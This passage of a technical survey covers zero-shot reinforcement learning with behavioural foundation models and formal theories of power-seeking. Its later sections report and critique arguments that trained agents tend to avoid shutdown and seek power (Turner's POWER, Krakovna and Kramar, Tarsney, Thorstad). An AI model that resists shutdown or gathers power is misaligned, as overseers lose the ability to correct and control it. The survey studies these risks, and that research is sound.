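$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)\cdot z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\phi(s)\cdot z - \phi(s)\cdot z_0)^2\big].$$

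The two logarithms mainly raise the lowest predicted rewards in $G$ and lower the highest in $N$. The last term keeps the predictions close to the least-squares fit. In the lottery example, BLS would raise the predicted reward of x, but whether the increase is large enough for the agent to choose D depends on $\lambda$ and the scale of the features.

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that give reward only for success. BLS raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with FB and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA, but in one large maze it lowered FB's success rate from 51.5% to 45.7%. For rewards that vary at every step, the researchers put the top 5% of states in $G$, and BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The extra computation took less than 1.5 seconds.

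BLS is not guaranteed to improve the policy. It relies on the observation that rewards with similar rankings tend to have similar best policies, which Tu and colleagues say is only empirical. The lotteries contain an exception where x is worth 1 and z is worth 0. The ranking is the same whether y is worth 0.5 or 0.97, but the best action is A in one case and D in the other. The best $\lambda$ also depends on how sparse the reward is, so the designer has to choose it for each kind of task.

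Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, correct the vector in another way. They note that an FB network already predicts how much more often a policy visits a state than the data do:

$$\frac{d_{\pi_z}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]\cdot B(s,a),$$

where the average is over the policy's starting pairs. Weighting the labelled rewards by this ratio gives an estimate of the policy's return without running it, so their method, ZOL, can search for a $z$ with a higher estimated return. In a toy task, most of the data lay near the inside of a ring. Least squares blurred the reward elsewhere, while ZOL recovered its shape from the same network, so the failure was in the inference and not in the features. ZOL raised the average return over 16 control tasks from 592 to 627. On OGBench the evidence is mixed. Asadulaev and colleagues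 report a small gain, but Tu and colleagues measured 40.2% for ZOL and 40.8% for least squares. The ratio comes from the same network whose errors ZOL is supposed to correct, which limits what it can repair.

### Rewards the agent sees only by acting

Sometimes nobody can score recorded states, for instance because the reward is a user's reaction. The agent then has to act and observe the reward. It could explore at random to collect labels, but it might take a very long time to reach the states that matter.

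Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, treat the choice of $z$ as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and learns only from the payoff. Each reward the agent observes updates a least-squares estimate $\hat z$. The matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum\phi\phi^\top$ records which feature directions it has already seen, much as $\Lambda_h$ did in reward-free exploration. In state $s$, the agent follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return:

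$$\arg\max_z\ \psi(s,z)\cdot\hat z + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,z)}.$$

The square root is large for policies that would visit unfamiliar features, so the agent tries them until it knows whether they pay.

Suppose the agent faces the lotteries with one feature per outcome, exact successor features and rewards without noise. Once it has seen x, y and z, it can estimate the reward for each almost exactly. It has already learned D's probabilities in pretraining, so it plays D on the "avoid z" task. The meta-learning agent described earlier settled on A because it tried to match the rewards to one of its practice tasks. An agent that estimates the weights directly avoids this problem.

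Rupf and colleagues prove that the regret summed over $n$ episodes grows no faster than about $d\sqrt n$, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. The proof requires perfect successor features, a reward that is linear in them up to noise, and an exact solution of the maximisation. It also covers only a version that keeps $z$ fixed within each episode. In tests with FB on 12 tasks, the agent needed five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match a least-squares policy computed from 50,000 labels. The theorem doesn't explain this speed, because with $d = 50$ and constants ignored, the bound on average regret, $d/\sqrt n$, is still about 22 after five episodes. When the features don't fit the reward, matching the least-squares policy may still leave a large regret.

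Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, arrive at nearly the same rule. They argue that the pretrained model should direct the exploration because this avoids wasted effort. If the model's features describe only position, for example, the agent gains nothing by trying different speeds. This is a risk when the user's reward does depend on speed, because the agent won't look for that dependence and couldn't represent it if it found it. Their experiments, on a 9-by-9 grid, are only a proof of concept, and they leave a complete regret bound to future work.

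### Adapting the agent after the handover

An agent can also start from the least-squares policy and improve it by acting. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) ask whether pretrained networks already contain better policies than the one that task inference returns. They keep the network's weights fixed and search only over $z$, which has at most a few hundred entries.

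One of their methods, ReLA, splits the return into the part that the fitted reward explains and the rest:

$$Q_r = \psi\cdot z_r + Q_{r-\phi\cdot z_r}.$$

The pretrained network supplies the first term, a small new network learns the other, and the agent adjusts $z$ to increase the sum. The other method, LoLA, tries several vectors near $z$ from the same state and moves $z$ towards those that earn more reward. This requires resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a real robot.

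Across 64 tasks and four pretrained models, these methods improved average returns by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. The pretrained networks therefore already contained better policies. When Sikchi and colleagues instead fine-tuned all the policy's weights, performance dropped at first. On the humanoid, the policy lost its abilities within a few steps and didn't quickly recover them.

The gains don't carry over to every task. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 episodes per task, and average success fell from 28.7% to 20.8% with ReLA and to 27.7% with LoLA. BLS reached 35.1% without using any of these episodes. The drop is probably because these tasks reward only success, so 20 episodes may contain very little to learn from.

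*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) used a much larger budget, 200,000 episodes per run, to search frozen networks for many good policies that behave differently. Having such a collection could help a robot that has damaged a leg. The search found large collections even in sparse-reward tasks where searching over a policy's weights failed. It is useful for finding out which behaviours a network contains, but it needs too many episodes to be a fast way to give the network a task. A behaviour that the network lacks still requires changing the weights, for which Zheng and colleagues allow a million steps.

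### The early benchmark and what followed

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of zero-shot agents, comparing 11 methods on 13 tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination of method, task and dataset. The tasks were reaching goals in a maze and moving a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot in various ways. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score across the three datasets and 85% on the best one.

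If poor data lower both learners' scores, the percentage doesn't show it. On one dataset, TD3 did badly on all the four-legged robot's tasks, so an agent could match its scores and still hardly move. Touati and colleagues therefore also reported TD3's scores when it collected its own data.

Methods have improved since. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) reports an average return of 714 on standard control tasks, compared with 661 for TD-JEPA and 648 for FB. These are raw returns, so we can't compare them with the 81%. Manipulation is still much harder. In Tu and colleagues' tests with BLS, FB succeeded in 54% of trials when it had to move one cube but only 3% when it had to move two. The best of the five feature sets reached 26% with two cubes.

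### Humanoids

Meta Motivo is a model for a simulated humanoid with 358 state variables and 69 action variables. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained it with FB while it acted in the simulator, and added a penalty for moving unlike the people in 29 hours of motion recordings (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). The recordings contain no rewards, but the penalty favours movement like that in the recordings, so the pretraining is not neutral between rewards.

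The tests covered 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and 990 new motions to imitate. On the rewards, Meta Motivo scored 61% as high as TD3, which trained from scratch on each one, and a larger version of Meta Motivo scored 72% as high. An idealised planner scored 18% higher than the smaller Meta Motivo but took at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode, compared with 12 seconds for Meta Motivo. Planners that used a learned model did much worse. These results support the earlier argument for FB over planning in large environments, at least when the agent has to act quickly.

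Fifty people also watched clips of Meta Motivo and TD3. They judged that the two agents accomplished the reward tasks about equally often, even though TD3 scored higher. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. So part of the gap in scores may not matter to the designer, whose reward formula doesn't specify how the movement should look. Looking more human-like is an advantage only if the designer wants it. Meta Motivo also struggles with tasks very different from the recordings, such as moving on the ground, and it can't handle objects or navigate.

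Similar models now run on real robots. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid followed rewards for its speed, wrist height and pelvis height. *P-BFM* (2026) added a depth camera, and the robot followed a reward for forward speed and pelvis height while crossing stair-like ground. These demonstrations show that task inference can work outside a simulator, but they don't measure how often it does. *Movens-Zero* (2026) presents its 30 trials on a real robot as examples of range, not as an estimate of the success rate.

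### How to test for more than a few rewards

A useful test starts by comparing the agent with both of Touati and colleagues' TD3 baselines. If the agent does worse than TD3 trained on the same data, the problem is in pretraining or task inference. If both do worse than TD3 trained on data it collected itself, the dataset is the likely cause.

The designer should fix all settings before looking at the test rewards. Jeen instead chose the point in training with the highest average score over all test tasks, which is reasonable only for comparing methods.

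Some of the test rewards should conflict with what the designer had in mind during training. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) does this by rewarding a hopper for hopping backwards and a pendulum for swinging down instead of up. These opposites are still simple, so the test should also include rewards for reaching either of two goals, for avoiding a rare state, and for quantities that the features may leave out. Rewards that weight the features randomly are a poor substitute because they often give nearly all behaviours about the same return, as Bendib and colleagues argued for practice tasks, so an agent can hardly fail the test.

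Better still, the designer can search for the worst reward. In a small environment this works as follows:

1. The designer picks a challenger, a policy that the agent may be unable to match, and records its occupancy.
2. The designer gives the agent a reward and records the occupancy of the policy it returns.
3. A linear programme finds the reward between 0 and 1 under which the challenger beats all the recorded answers by the most.
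4. The designer gives the agent this reward, adds its answer to the record and repeats step 3, until the agent's new answer no longer reduces the challenger's lead.

Suppose the agent has stored A, B and C, the challenger is D, and the starting reward is for x alone. The agent answers with A. D's greatest lead over A is on the reward for y alone, but there the agent answers with B, which beats D. D's greatest lead over the better of A and B is on "avoid z". The agent has no better answer for that reward, so the search ends with the agent's true worst-case regret, 0.03. Finding the challenger is the hard part. A search like PWSEP's may get stuck in a large environment, so finding no failure proves little, though any failure it does find is conclusive.

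The results should list every reward, because an average can hide complete failures. These are some of the returns that Asadulaev and colleagues report:

| Task | FB | TD-JEPA | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, walking backwards | 926 | 984 | 957 |
| Cheetah, running | 125 | 190 | 190 |
| Maze, top left | 890 | 473 | 905 |
| Maze, bottom right | 165 | 50 | 225 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 592 | 553 | 627 |

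ZOL reaches one corner of the maze reliably and does badly on another, but its average of 627 doesn't show this. Without a baseline for each task, we also can't tell whether the low scores come from the agent or from the data. Jeen's summary score, the interquartile mean, is even less suitable for finding failures on individual tasks because it leaves out the lowest quarter of results. Jeen also plots the distribution of scores over all tasks, which does show the failures.

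Matching the baseline on all 13 of Touati and colleagues' tasks would not support a claim about every reward. An agent could do so by storing one policy trained for each task, and it might be useless for everything else. The tasks also aren't a random sample of rewards, because people chose them as natural things for a walker or a cheetah to do. Even if they were, 13 successes out of 13 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 21% of rewards. About 300 successes without a failure would lower that bound to 1%, but only for rewards drawn from the same distribution, and the worst reward could still be in the remaining 1%.

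## Readiness for any reward as a measure of power

An agent's average score over random reward functions is a poor guide to its score on the one where it does worst, but that average is closely related to a formal definition of power. Turner and colleagues view power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and average the best attainable return over a prior on reward functions.

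### Defining POWER

Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and let $V^*_r(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can earn from state $s$ under the reward $r$. For a reward prior $\beta$, Turner and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\big[V^*_r(s) - r(s)\big].$$

The definition of POWER subtracts $r(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't influence that reward. The later rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns their weighted sum into a weighted average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

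Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any of $n$ permanent outcomes, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A perfect planner moves to the best one and collects its value at every later step, so POWER is the expected maximum of the $n$ values. The maximum is below $t$ with probability $t^n$, so its expected value is $n/(n+1)$. POWER is 1/2 with one reachable outcome, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

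In the four lotteries, the agent can't reach any outcome with certainty, and its POWER before choosing is about 0.713.

POWER depends mainly on steps that the agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, two states differ in POWER by at most $1-\gamma$ if the agent can move from either to the other in one step with certainty. When $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is 0.01.

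### From the power of a state to the readiness of an agent

POWER assumes a perfect optimiser, so it describes a state and not the agent in it. Pretraining can't change a state's POWER, but it can change how much of that potential the agent can use.

Turner and colleagues cover imperfect agents in an appendix. Their suboptimal POWER replaces the best return with the return of the policy $\pi_r$ that the agent actually follows for each reward. If we subtract one quantity from the other, $r(s)$ cancels:

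$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) - \mathrm{POWER}^{\text{agent}}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\big[V^*_r(s) - V^{\pi_r}_r(s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's average regret from $s$, on the scale of POWER. For example, an agent that can reach three outcomes but always goes to the same one attains 1/2, when it could attain 3/4. Its average regret is 1/4, and training can remove all of it. To exceed 3/4, the agent would need to be in a state from which it could reach more outcomes.

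If regret from $s$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every reward in the prior, suboptimal POWER is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ of POWER. For example, when $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\varepsilon = 2.5$, the gap is at most about 0.05. The exploration guarantee uses undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps, so the corresponding bound is $\varepsilon/H$ per step. Both guarantees usually average over starting states, so a state where the agent starts with probability $p$ may have regret of up to $\varepsilon/p$, and the guarantee doesn't cover states where the agent never starts.

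The implication is much weaker in the other direction. The agent that has stored A, B and C but not D has an average regret of only 0.00017, so it attains almost all the POWER available in the lotteries. Because regret is never negative, this average means that at most 1.7% of rewards can have a regret above 0.01, but the designer's reward may be one of them.

The identity also makes Ollivier's training objective, maximising expected return, equivalent to maximising suboptimal POWER averaged over the starting states, provided both use the same prior.

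An imperfect agent may also be better off in a state with less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent has an enormous number of actions. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right state, nearly all lead to a single outcome, and two other outcomes each require one particular action. With independent uniform values, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions attains only 1/2 on the right, so it can do better on the left until it learns more.

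### Why more options usually mean more power

A prior that rewards only being switched off gives the off state the highest possible POWER. To say anything general about which states are powerful, Turner and colleagues therefore look at what happens when they permute rewards across states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so surviving is best in the other four. The same holds for any three different values, because swapping death's value with either fruit's turns every assignment that favours death into one that favours survival.

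The general theorem concerns two states $s$ and $s'$ and the patterns of discounted visits that policies can produce from each. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern from $s'$ that is strictly best for some reward into a pattern available from $s$. Turner and colleagues then say that $s$ contains a copy of the options at $s'$. In that case, for any bounded prior and any discount factor, at least as many permutations of the prior give $s$ more POWER than $s'$ as give it less.

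A related theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent can also stay permanently in other states, at least as many permutations favour ending up in one of those as favour shutdown.

The theorem requires an exact copy, which is hard to get when transitions are random. For example, suppose the agent can only play D in one state but can choose among A, B and C in another. No relabelling of x, y and z turns D's probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) into those of A, B or C, so the theorem doesn't apply. A separate calculation is needed to show that its conclusion still holds here and that, for any reward that isn't the same everywhere, D alone is better in at most a third of the permutations.

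An action that leads to more POWER is not necessarily optimal more often. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with two neighbouring states. The agent can settle in any of three states from the first, which has a POWER of 3/4, but in only two of those three from the second, which has a POWER of 2/3. Going to the second is still optimal for two thirds of random rewards, because it is the quicker route whenever the best of the three states is one of those two.

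### Attainable utility preservation

If a designer gives a factory robot the wrong reward and it breaks an expensive machine, correcting the reward doesn't repair the machine. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes attainable utility preservation to reduce such damage. The agent pursues its main reward but pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of $k$ auxiliary rewards. Up to details of scaling, it maximises

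$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q^*_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could earn on auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that reward afterwards, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many other rewards also stays able to pursue the one the designer should have given it.

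The three-outcome example shows what the penalty measures. Suppose the auxiliary rewards give each outcome an independent uniform value. On the scale of POWER and with $\lambda = 1$, the average penalties are then:

| Effect of the action | Change in POWER | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Closes off one of three outcomes | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| Opens up a fourth outcome | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Replaces one of three outcomes with a new one | 0 | 0.1 |

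The penalty discourages gaining power as well as losing it. Replacing one outcome with another incurs the largest penalty, even though POWER stays the same, because taking absolute values prevents gains on some rewards from cancelling losses on others.

In small gridworlds, agents with randomly generated auxiliary rewards acted conservatively and still did their tasks effectively, even though random rewards contain no information about what the designer wants. Turner also tested the method in SafeLife, a set of more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where it reduced side effects with little extra computation and without hurting performance on the intended task.

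Random auxiliary rewards can miss the same things as random test rewards. An agent that permanently removed action D would receive an average penalty of only 0.00017, about 1/500 of the penalty for closing off one of three outcomes. A designer who cares about avoiding z would have to include a reward for it. The penalty also depends on accurate predictions for every auxiliary reward, so the penalty for breaking a machine will be wrong if the agent doesn't know what it could have done with it. Turner presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says it doesn't reliably prevent power-seeking.

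The dissertation also analyses a game in which the agent must act before a human tells it the objective. The agent's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. If it earns no reward in the meantime and will plan perfectly afterwards, this means being where POWER is highest when the objective arrives. The agent therefore has a direct reason to keep its options open, whatever the objective turns out to be.

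### How much depends on the reward prior

POWER is a single number only because someone has chosen a prior. All four priors below treat the outcomes x, y and z alike, yet they disagree about how much each extra outcome adds:

| Values of the three outcomes | One reachable | Two reachable | Three reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| One at random is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
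| One at random is worth 0, the others 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| The same random value for all three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the prior in the third row, which includes the task "avoid z", removing D from the lotteries causes a loss of 0.01, about 60 times the loss under the uniform prior.

The theorems cover every bounded prior by counting permutations, and they count each permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards.

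Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for claims that need fewer assumptions about the prior. Tarsney considers agents that maximise the expected utility of a final outcome, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function in advance and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that a second offers, and some more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. This is because, as with the corners of the occupancy polytope, any lottery outside the smaller set beats everything in that set for some utility function. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position.

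Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so there may be no answer to which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of such agents under all these distributions. The proof uses two positions and three outcomes, x, y and z. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others at 50% each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. If the goal is to avoid z, the first position returns 1 and the second 0.8. If only x has value, they return 0.5 and 0.6. POWER with independent uniform values ranks the first position slightly higher, at 0.625 compared with 0.6, but only because of that prior. Ignorance about goals doesn't by itself determine which position should rank higher.

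The prior also explains an objection that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only, say, count sheep in different ways. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and the theorem then favours entering it and staying forever. Thorstad argues that, if this is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If instead a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, counting states tells us little about shutdown either.

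POWER in Dreamland is 0.99 if its 99 states have independent values. If they all share one value, it is 0.5, the same as for a single shutdown state. The example therefore seems a good objection to counting states without asking which differences between them matter, but not to POWER under a prior that reflects those differences. A designer who wants to use POWER has to supply such a prior, and the theorems don't provide one.

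### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about perfect optimisers. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property they call retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable input, such as a reward function, and can lead to outcomes in a set $A$ or a set $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a permutation of the input turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$.

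A learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the best is retargetable in this way, even though it sometimes makes mistakes. At least four times as many settings then make it favour four of the actions over the remaining one as the reverse. An agent that always picks the same outcome isn't retargetable, however much POWER its state has.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can make it leave. A more capable algorithm could explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping their values makes it leave.

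A guarantee for every reward similarly implies that changing the reward changes where the agent ends up, except when outcomes are nearly tied. For example, if an agent's normalised regret is at most 0.05 and one permanent outcome is worth at least 0.2 more than any other, the agent fails to reach that outcome at most a quarter of the time.

This reply still assumes that the reward determines what the agent pursues. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite a later argument by Turner that capable learning algorithms don't necessarily produce agents that optimise their reward. Reward changes the network during training, but doesn't ensure that the network will seek reward in new situations.

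Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this gap by assuming that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from all reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to run there may have acquired the goal of either getting the coin or reaching the end of the level.

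They then put the agent in a new state from which it can't get back to any state seen in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Permuting the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the counting argument applies again. If there are $n$ states that the agent can reach and keep revisiting, and its discount rate is low enough, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

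Some of this comes from how the model treats shutdown. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward is negative, so even a state the agent revisits only occasionally can be worth more than shutdown. The assumption of a random goal is more doubtful. A network that computes rewards from features usually can't change its reward for one unseen state without changing it for similar ones, so what it learned in training may rule out most of the permutations. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

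### What follows about real agents

Thorstad makes the same criticism of the whole approach. If a person values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values describes someone who prefers robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the original person more likely to commit one. The number of permuted goals that favour a behaviour is relevant only if training could easily have produced those goals.

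Tarsney's argument assumes that we don't know an agent's goals, and Thorstad replies that we know more about them than that. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and offers as evidence that it refused for the right moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act when pursuing a goal. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they don't model how training shapes goals.

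Thorstad also distinguishes wanting power from being willing to do anything to get it. Most people have a use for money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. An agent with high POWER is well placed to pursue its goals, which might be to help people or save whales. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the further claim that agents would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get power. Turner and Tadepalli grant that their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents, and say the results aren't concerning if an AI's goals match human interests. In the dissertation, Turner estimates a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years, but doesn't derive this figure from the theorems.

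In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives agents randomly selected desires and finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people might not keep options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

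One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another proposes. Each friend then has complete power over the order. POWER treats other people as part of the transition probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether an agent gains options because people help it or because it has overpowered them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

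The prediction is most informative for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having that power is close to the best possible position for every utility function, so the agent would want it unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up a lot. Where many agents hold each other in check, as people do now, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do.

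## Separating what an agent can do from what it is told to do

A policy's return is the inner product of its occupancy and the reward, which suggests representing the two separately in the agent. The agent learns once where its actions lead. The designer then specifies an objective, corrects it if the agent does something unwelcome, and replaces it when the job changes. Each new objective requires only a new vector $z$ for an FB agent, whereas an ordinary agent has to be retrained. This is most useful to a designer who expects to get the reward wrong at first, since each attempt takes seconds instead of days.

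### Asking people after exploring

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts they prefer than to write a reward function. In earlier theory, such as that of Pacchiano and colleagues, the agent acts, a person compares the results, the agent updates its model, and the cycle repeats, so the person has to be available throughout. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the data first:

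1. The agent explores without a reward and estimates the transition probabilities.
2. It uses this model to pick pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, and runs both policies in each pair.
3. People say which run of each pair they prefer. They can all work at the same time.
4. The agent finds the reward weights that make these answers most likely, and plans for that reward.

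The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a person prefers run 1 to run 0 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the runs' total rewards and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If run 1 has a total reward of 1 and run 0 has a total reward of 0, the person prefers run 1 about 73% of the time.

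Leaving out the horizon and logarithms, Zhan and colleagues need about

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ answers} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ pairs of runs,}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ for any difference in return that can occur. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound requires an answer for every pair. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and returns of at most 1, $S^2Ad$ is 40 million and $\kappa^2d^2$ is about 2,600. Almost all the work is therefore learning the environment, which needs no people. The same runs can also serve for another reward, provided it is linear in the same features.

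In the lotteries, people only have to compare outcomes. The agent already knows D's probabilities, so if people judge x and y equally good and z worse, it can work out that D is best without anyone having seen D. But D is best only if the values of x and y differ by less than about 7% of the gap between x and z. On the scale where that gap is 1, it takes roughly 3,500 direct comparisons of x with y to bring two standard errors below this margin.

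Long tasks are harder because they can have larger returns, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest possible return. If one run's return is higher by 9, the person picks the worse run about once in 8,100 answers. If it is higher by 10, they do so about once in 22,000, so it takes a very large number of answers to tell the two gaps apart. Raising the largest possible return from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 19 million.

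To avoid this, Zhan and colleagues also consider asking people to compare two actions in the same state, judged by the return each would lead to under optimal play afterwards. The difference between these two returns is usually much smaller than a whole return. However, this version loses part of the separation between what the agent can do and what it is told to do, because someone who prefers D to A is reporting both a dislike of z and a belief about how often each action leads there. If those odds change, their answer may be out of date even though their opinion of z is the same.

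### What competence at many goals implies

An agent that does well on enough different goals must have learned approximate transition probabilities for its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover those probabilities from it.

The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that depends on the goal and on what has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking a certain action next, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times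 the best possible chance, for every goal of this kind. For $n > 1$, the recovered probability $\hat P$ of any transition with true probability $P$ then satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, an observer gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and sees which one it chooses. Suppose the robot in the flat can succeed by getting through the sticky bedroom door on more than $k$ of its next 100 tries, or on at most $k$, and must commit to one with its first action. The best choice is "more than $k$" up to $k = 79$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 80$. By raising $k$ and seeing where the robot switches, the observer learns that the door opens about 80% of the time.

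With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound puts the estimate for the door within 0.06 of the truth. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have learned the door's probability this accurately if its goals are about nine times as long. For rare events, the possible error is larger relative to the probability being estimated. Suppose each lottery is followed by a fresh start, so that every state stays reachable. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, the estimated chance of z could be off by 0.021 for D and 0.032 for A. The true values are 0.02 and 0.05, so the estimates could come out in the wrong order, and an agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without its policy revealing which action is safer.

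Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next state. To see why, suppose we change all four lotteries so that they end in z 99% of the time and follow their old probabilities otherwise. This shrinks every action's return by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount, so the best action for each reward stays the same. An agent that always picks the best action therefore behaves the same before and after the change, even though D's risk of z rises from 2% to about 99%.

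The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but a simplified version of the recovery algorithm still worked. Its average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the longest goal length at which the agent's average failure rate was low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to partially observed environments.

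The theorem supports separating what an agent can do from what it is told to do, because transition probabilities don't depend on the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, and their proof needs the agent to be competent at only about $n$ suitably chosen goals. Learning to do a few simple tasks well can therefore require enough knowledge to do all the others.

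But the theorem shows only that the agent contains this information, not that it plans with it or could pursue another kind of objective if given one. To pursue such an objective, someone would have to extract the model and run a planner on it. An exact FB representation is more convenient because it provides both the transition probabilities, which the successor measure determines through the Bellman equation, and a way to obtain a policy for each reward.

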